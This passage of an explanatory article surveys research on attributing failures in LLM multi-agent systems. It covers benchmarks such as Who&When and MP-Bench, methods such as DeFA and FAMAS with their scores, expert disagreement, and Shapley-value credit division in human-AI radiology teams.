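Under the earliest-error rule, the reader caused the failure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise recommends naming the first upstream failure for which the log contains evidence, because the last visible error may only be where the problem came to light. But someone who wants to repair the team could reasonably name the checker. Teams have checkers because agents misread things, and a checker that opened the table would catch other mistakes too. The analyst's arithmetic was correct, so whether it made a mistake depends on whether its job included checking the source.

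The definition is also somewhat ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues write that later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If this includes repairing later mistakes, even a harmless early slip could count as decisive, because the run would succeed after the slip was corrected. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) requires that the error remain unrepaired at the end of the run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) instead looks for the earliest step at which the run went off course in a way that led to the failure, which may not be the step whose correction would have prevented it.

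Sometimes a team fails even though no single result is wrong. *Dittany* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents planning a family trip with a budget of $3,000. The agents find lodging for $2,880 and transport for $720. Both records are valid, but together they exceed the budget by $600. A program that had to name one agent might choose the one that assembled the itinerary. But that agent had received no lodging option that both suited the family and fitted the budget with the chosen transport, so someone had to search for more options.

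### The first large test

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 logs of failed runs by 127 systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, each for a single question, and each of these produced one log. The other 58 logs came from Magentic-One, which people designed by hand.

Three experts divided the logs among themselves and recorded which agent caused the error, at which step and why. They were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those until all three agreed. Each expert then checked another's work. The annotation took about 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per log.

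The researchers had a language model look for the error in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the error. These averages for GPT-4o give equal weight to the two kinds of system and to tests with and without the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Named the right agent | Named the exact step |
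|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The best scores, 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for locating the step, came from different methods. Reading the whole log helped the model compare the agents but not locate the step. Naming the agent is also easier. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may act many times in a run, so a program can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent.

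The methods did better at finding patterns across many failures. On the Magentic-One logs, all three correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. This could help an overseer decide which agent to improve first, though a program that simply blamed the busiest agent might sometimes identify that agent too.

### The best results so far

Those scores are well out of date. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) appears to have the highest published scores pooled across all 184 runs. Its program maps which steps used information from earlier ones, marks suspicious steps, and traces how each affected the rest of the run. A language model then chooses the decisive error.

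In one example, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings. A second agent overlooked *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth in the table, but included the film just below it, so the final answer was five films instead of six. The program attributed the error to the second agent's step, as the human experts had.

Deng and colleagues also reran the three older methods. These are the results when every method used GLM-5.2, a newer language model:

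| Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 46.7% |
| One step at a time | 46.7% | 27.2% | 41.3% |
| Repeated halving | 54.9% | 31.5% | 44.6% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 57.1% |

Even the best program names the wrong agent in more than a quarter of failures and the wrong step in almost half. The whole-log method often misses by only one step. The model may be miscounting, or it may be choosing a step next to the one the experts chose. But many of these runs have fewer than ten steps, so a guess can easily land within one step of the right one.

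Better procedures have helped even without a newer model. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) also used GPT-4o and did not give it the correct answers to the tasks. Their program traces back from the final mistake, looks for agents stuck in loops, and has the model judge which of up to four candidate errors was decisive. It found the exact step where the decisive error occurred in 50% of the runs by algorithm-built systems and 32.8% of those by Magentic-One. The best of the three methods that Zhang and colleagues tested found it in 16.6% and 8.8% when the model was not given the correct answers.

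The computation required is also falling. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) gives the model only the steps connected to the final result, with a short overview of the rest. In the paper's main tests, which included runs averaging 156 steps, this approach was two to three percentage points more accurate than the best of ten other methods and used 66% to 90% fewer tokens than that method. The paper does not compare it with DeFA.

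### Planted errors are easier to find

Some published scores are much higher because researchers planted the errors themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failures made by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the run only if it then failed. This gives better evidence of the cause than an expert's opinion does, because the same run succeeded without the error.

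But planted errors seem to be much easier to find than natural ones. Given the whole log at once, GLM-5.2 located the exact step in 69.7% of the Who&When Pro runs that Deng and colleagues tested, compared with 17.9% of the original Who&When runs. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap for a program that learns from labelled failures which words and text fragments mark the faulty step. The program found 90.9% of planted errors but only 27.1% of the errors in TraceElephant, a collection of natural failures.

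The two kinds of failure also differed in length and number. The natural failures had about 27 steps each, while the runs with planted errors had about six records. The program had 6,257 planted failures to learn from and test on, but only 218 natural ones. Even so, planting an error can leave clues to its location. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one system the agent's recorded reasoning stopped at the planted error, and *BLADE* (2026) reports having to remove data that revealed where errors had been inserted. An overseer choosing a program should therefore give much more weight to its results on natural failures.

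### Comparing repeated runs

A program can also look for actions that occur more often when a team fails than when it succeeds. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, borrowed this idea, called *spectrum analysis*, from software testing. Their method, FAMAS, repeats a failed task 20 times. A language model turns each log into a list of agents, actions and results, and groups actions that mean the same thing. The program then scores each action in the original run.

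The scoring starts from a standard formula. If F is the number of failed runs that contain an action, and S is the number of successful runs that contain it, then

suspicion = ½ × [F ÷ (all failed runs) + F ÷ (F + S)]

Suppose that 12 of the 21 runs, including the original, fail. A badly worded web search appears in ten failed runs and one successful run, so its score is ½ × (10/12 + 10/11), or 0.87. A planning step appears in every run, so its score is ½ × (12/12 + 12/21), or 0.79. The search looks more suspicious, even though planning appears in more failed runs.

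Ge and colleagues then adjust the score for how typical the action is of its agent and how often it occurs in the original run. Their settings multiply the score of an action that occurs twice by about 7.6 and give no increase to one that occurs once. If the planning step occurred twice and the search once, planning would rank first.

FAMAS correctly identified the agent that caused the error in 57.6% of the Who&When runs and the action that caused it in 29.3%. With the standard formula alone, it identified the correct action in 21.2%. Most of the gain came from the long Magentic-One runs, so the method may work partly by detecting agents that repeat themselves.

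FAMAS took about 105 minutes per failure on average. It also requires the task's correct answer to determine which runs succeeded. If every run fails, the second part of the formula equals one for every action, and the standard score depends only on how common the action is.

### When experts disagree

All the Who&When scores measure agreement with a single answer for each run. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experts would independently choose the same answer, using MP-Bench, a benchmark built from 289 logs. Three experts with at least five years' experience in AI worked separately through every log. For each step, they recorded whether it helped cause the failure, and if so, why and what the agent should have done instead. This took about 346 hours.

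Of the steps that at least one expert flagged, all three flagged 16.2%, two flagged 27.8%, and only one flagged 56.1%. Some disagreements were about how the team should have approached the task. For example, an expert who expected the agents to search the web first might fault a step that another expert saw as a reasonable attempt to solve the problem with code.

These figures measure disagreement about individual steps, and experts may disagree less often about the main cause. In the second-readings example, one expert might flag only the reader, another the reader and the checker, and a third all three agents. They would disagree about two of the three steps but agree that the reader was at fault.

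Annotators agreed much more often in another benchmark, *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), which asked them to identify one critical error. At least two of three annotators agreed in 98.2% of failures from one set of tasks and 91.9% from another. Agreement between two of three is easier to reach than unanimity, and the two benchmarks used different tasks. Still, the two results together suggest that experts can often agree on a leading cause while disagreeing about what else went wrong.

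MP-Bench ranks steps by how many experts flagged them. The researchers ran each language model three times, ranked the steps by how often the model flagged them, and compared the two rankings. A score of 1 means the model's ranking matched the experts'. On the hand-designed system's long runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for random choice. On the shorter runs, it scored 0.79, compared with 0.31.

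In and colleagues conclude from these results that earlier benchmarks understated how well language models attribute errors. That is probably true to some extent, since a benchmark with one accepted answer counts every other defensible answer as wrong. But a ranking score of 0.44 is still low enough that the models could be making many real mistakes, and it can't be compared directly with the percentages from Who&When.

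The ranking would suit an overseer better than a single name. If the program flags the reader in all its runs and the checker in two, she can look at both steps and decide which to fix. Using several models helps, and the best combination scored 0.50 on the long runs. But if she wants to discipline someone, even a unanimous result isn't proof, because the models could all make the same mistake.

### Finding a fault and dividing credit

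An overseer who wants to know how much each member contributes in general can use the *Shapley value*, a calculation from cooperative game theory. It averages what a member adds over every order in which the members could join the team.

Suppose guessing gives the right diagnosis in 50% of cases. A radiologist working alone is right in 80%, an AI alone in 90%, and the two together in 93.2%. There are two possible orders of joining:

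| Order of joining | Radiologist adds | AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist, then AI | 30 points | 13.2 points |
| AI, then radiologist | 3.2 points | 40 points |
| Average | 16.6 points | 26.6 points |

The averages add up to 43.2 points, the pair's improvement over guessing. A manager could use them to divide a bonus or compare the value of the two members, provided she accepts the starting point. Always answering "no bleed" is right 50% of the time if half the scans show no bleed, and 70% of the time if 70% show none. Moving from 50% to 70% would lower the radiologist's value from 16.6 points to 6.6 and the AI's from 26.6 to 16.6, even if the other accuracies stayed the same.

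The Shapley value cannot show who erred on a particular scan. In the error formula's example, Team A makes 68 wrong diagnoses per 1,000 scans. The AI makes the first error in 50 of them, and the radiologist changes a correct reading in the other 18. In those 18 cases, the radiologist alone made the mistake, although the AI receives more of the credit overall.

A different radiologist might correct 32 of the AI's 100 errors and never change a correct reading. This pair would also get 68 diagnoses wrong, but all 68 would have started as AI errors. If this radiologist were also right 80% of the time when working alone, the Shapley values would be the same for both pairs. They depend only on the four accuracies, so they can't show whether a radiologist changed 18 correct readings to wrong ones or none.

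### Teams that include people

None of the methods above appears to have been properly tested on natural failures by teams that include people. An overview of attribution benchmarks in *CatchBench* (2026) describes only runs by AI agents. *POIROT* (2026) comes closer because it includes a rehabilitation team whose possible sources of failure include clinical agents, a walking device, a patient and a parent. In one of its five test errors, a parent presses for more sessions than the treatment plan allows. But the researchers designed that error, so it provides little evidence about the mistakes people make on their own. The X-ray audit by Luthra and colleagues traced a real scientist's errors, but it started from corrections someone had already made rather than from unexplained failures.

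Human errors would probably be harder for software to trace because people do so much without leaving a record. A radiologist may misread a scan before she types anything, or change her mind after a colleague phones. Duan and colleagues' program scores every record in the log and selects the one with the highest score. If the colleague made the mistake on the phone, the program would still select a record, and might attribute the mistake to the AI.

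Repeated runs are hardly practical for human members either. FAMAS can give an AI agent the same task 20 times, but a radiologist who rereads a scan will remember it. Researchers could use 20 different radiologists, but that would show how radiologists tend to fail on that scan, not why this one did.

A better test would use cases with known diagnoses and record the radiologist's opinion before she saw the AI's reading. Several experts would independently label the causes of the failures, using everything the researchers had recorded. The software would analyse the same cases twice, once with the full record and once with only what a hospital normally stores. The difference in accuracy would show how much the software depends on information that hospitals don't usually keep.

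Hospitals could also have people review these failures. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes meetings to trace a failure from the information given to the AI, through its output and the clinician's interpretation, to the patient's outcome. Reviewers could recommend changes to the software, training or workflow without having to choose between blaming the AI and blaming the clinician. They could also ask the radiologist about the phone call, though her memory might be wrong. The paper describes a framework but does not test whether reviewers find the right cause.

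Attribution software should at least be able to report when it cannot identify the cause of an error. *CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents already in use, describes a system that reruns a failure where feasible, changing the model, its instructions or its tools separately. If this does not isolate the cause, the system records "multi-cause or unknown". That label might often be the right one in a hospital that stores only the AI's reading and the signed report.
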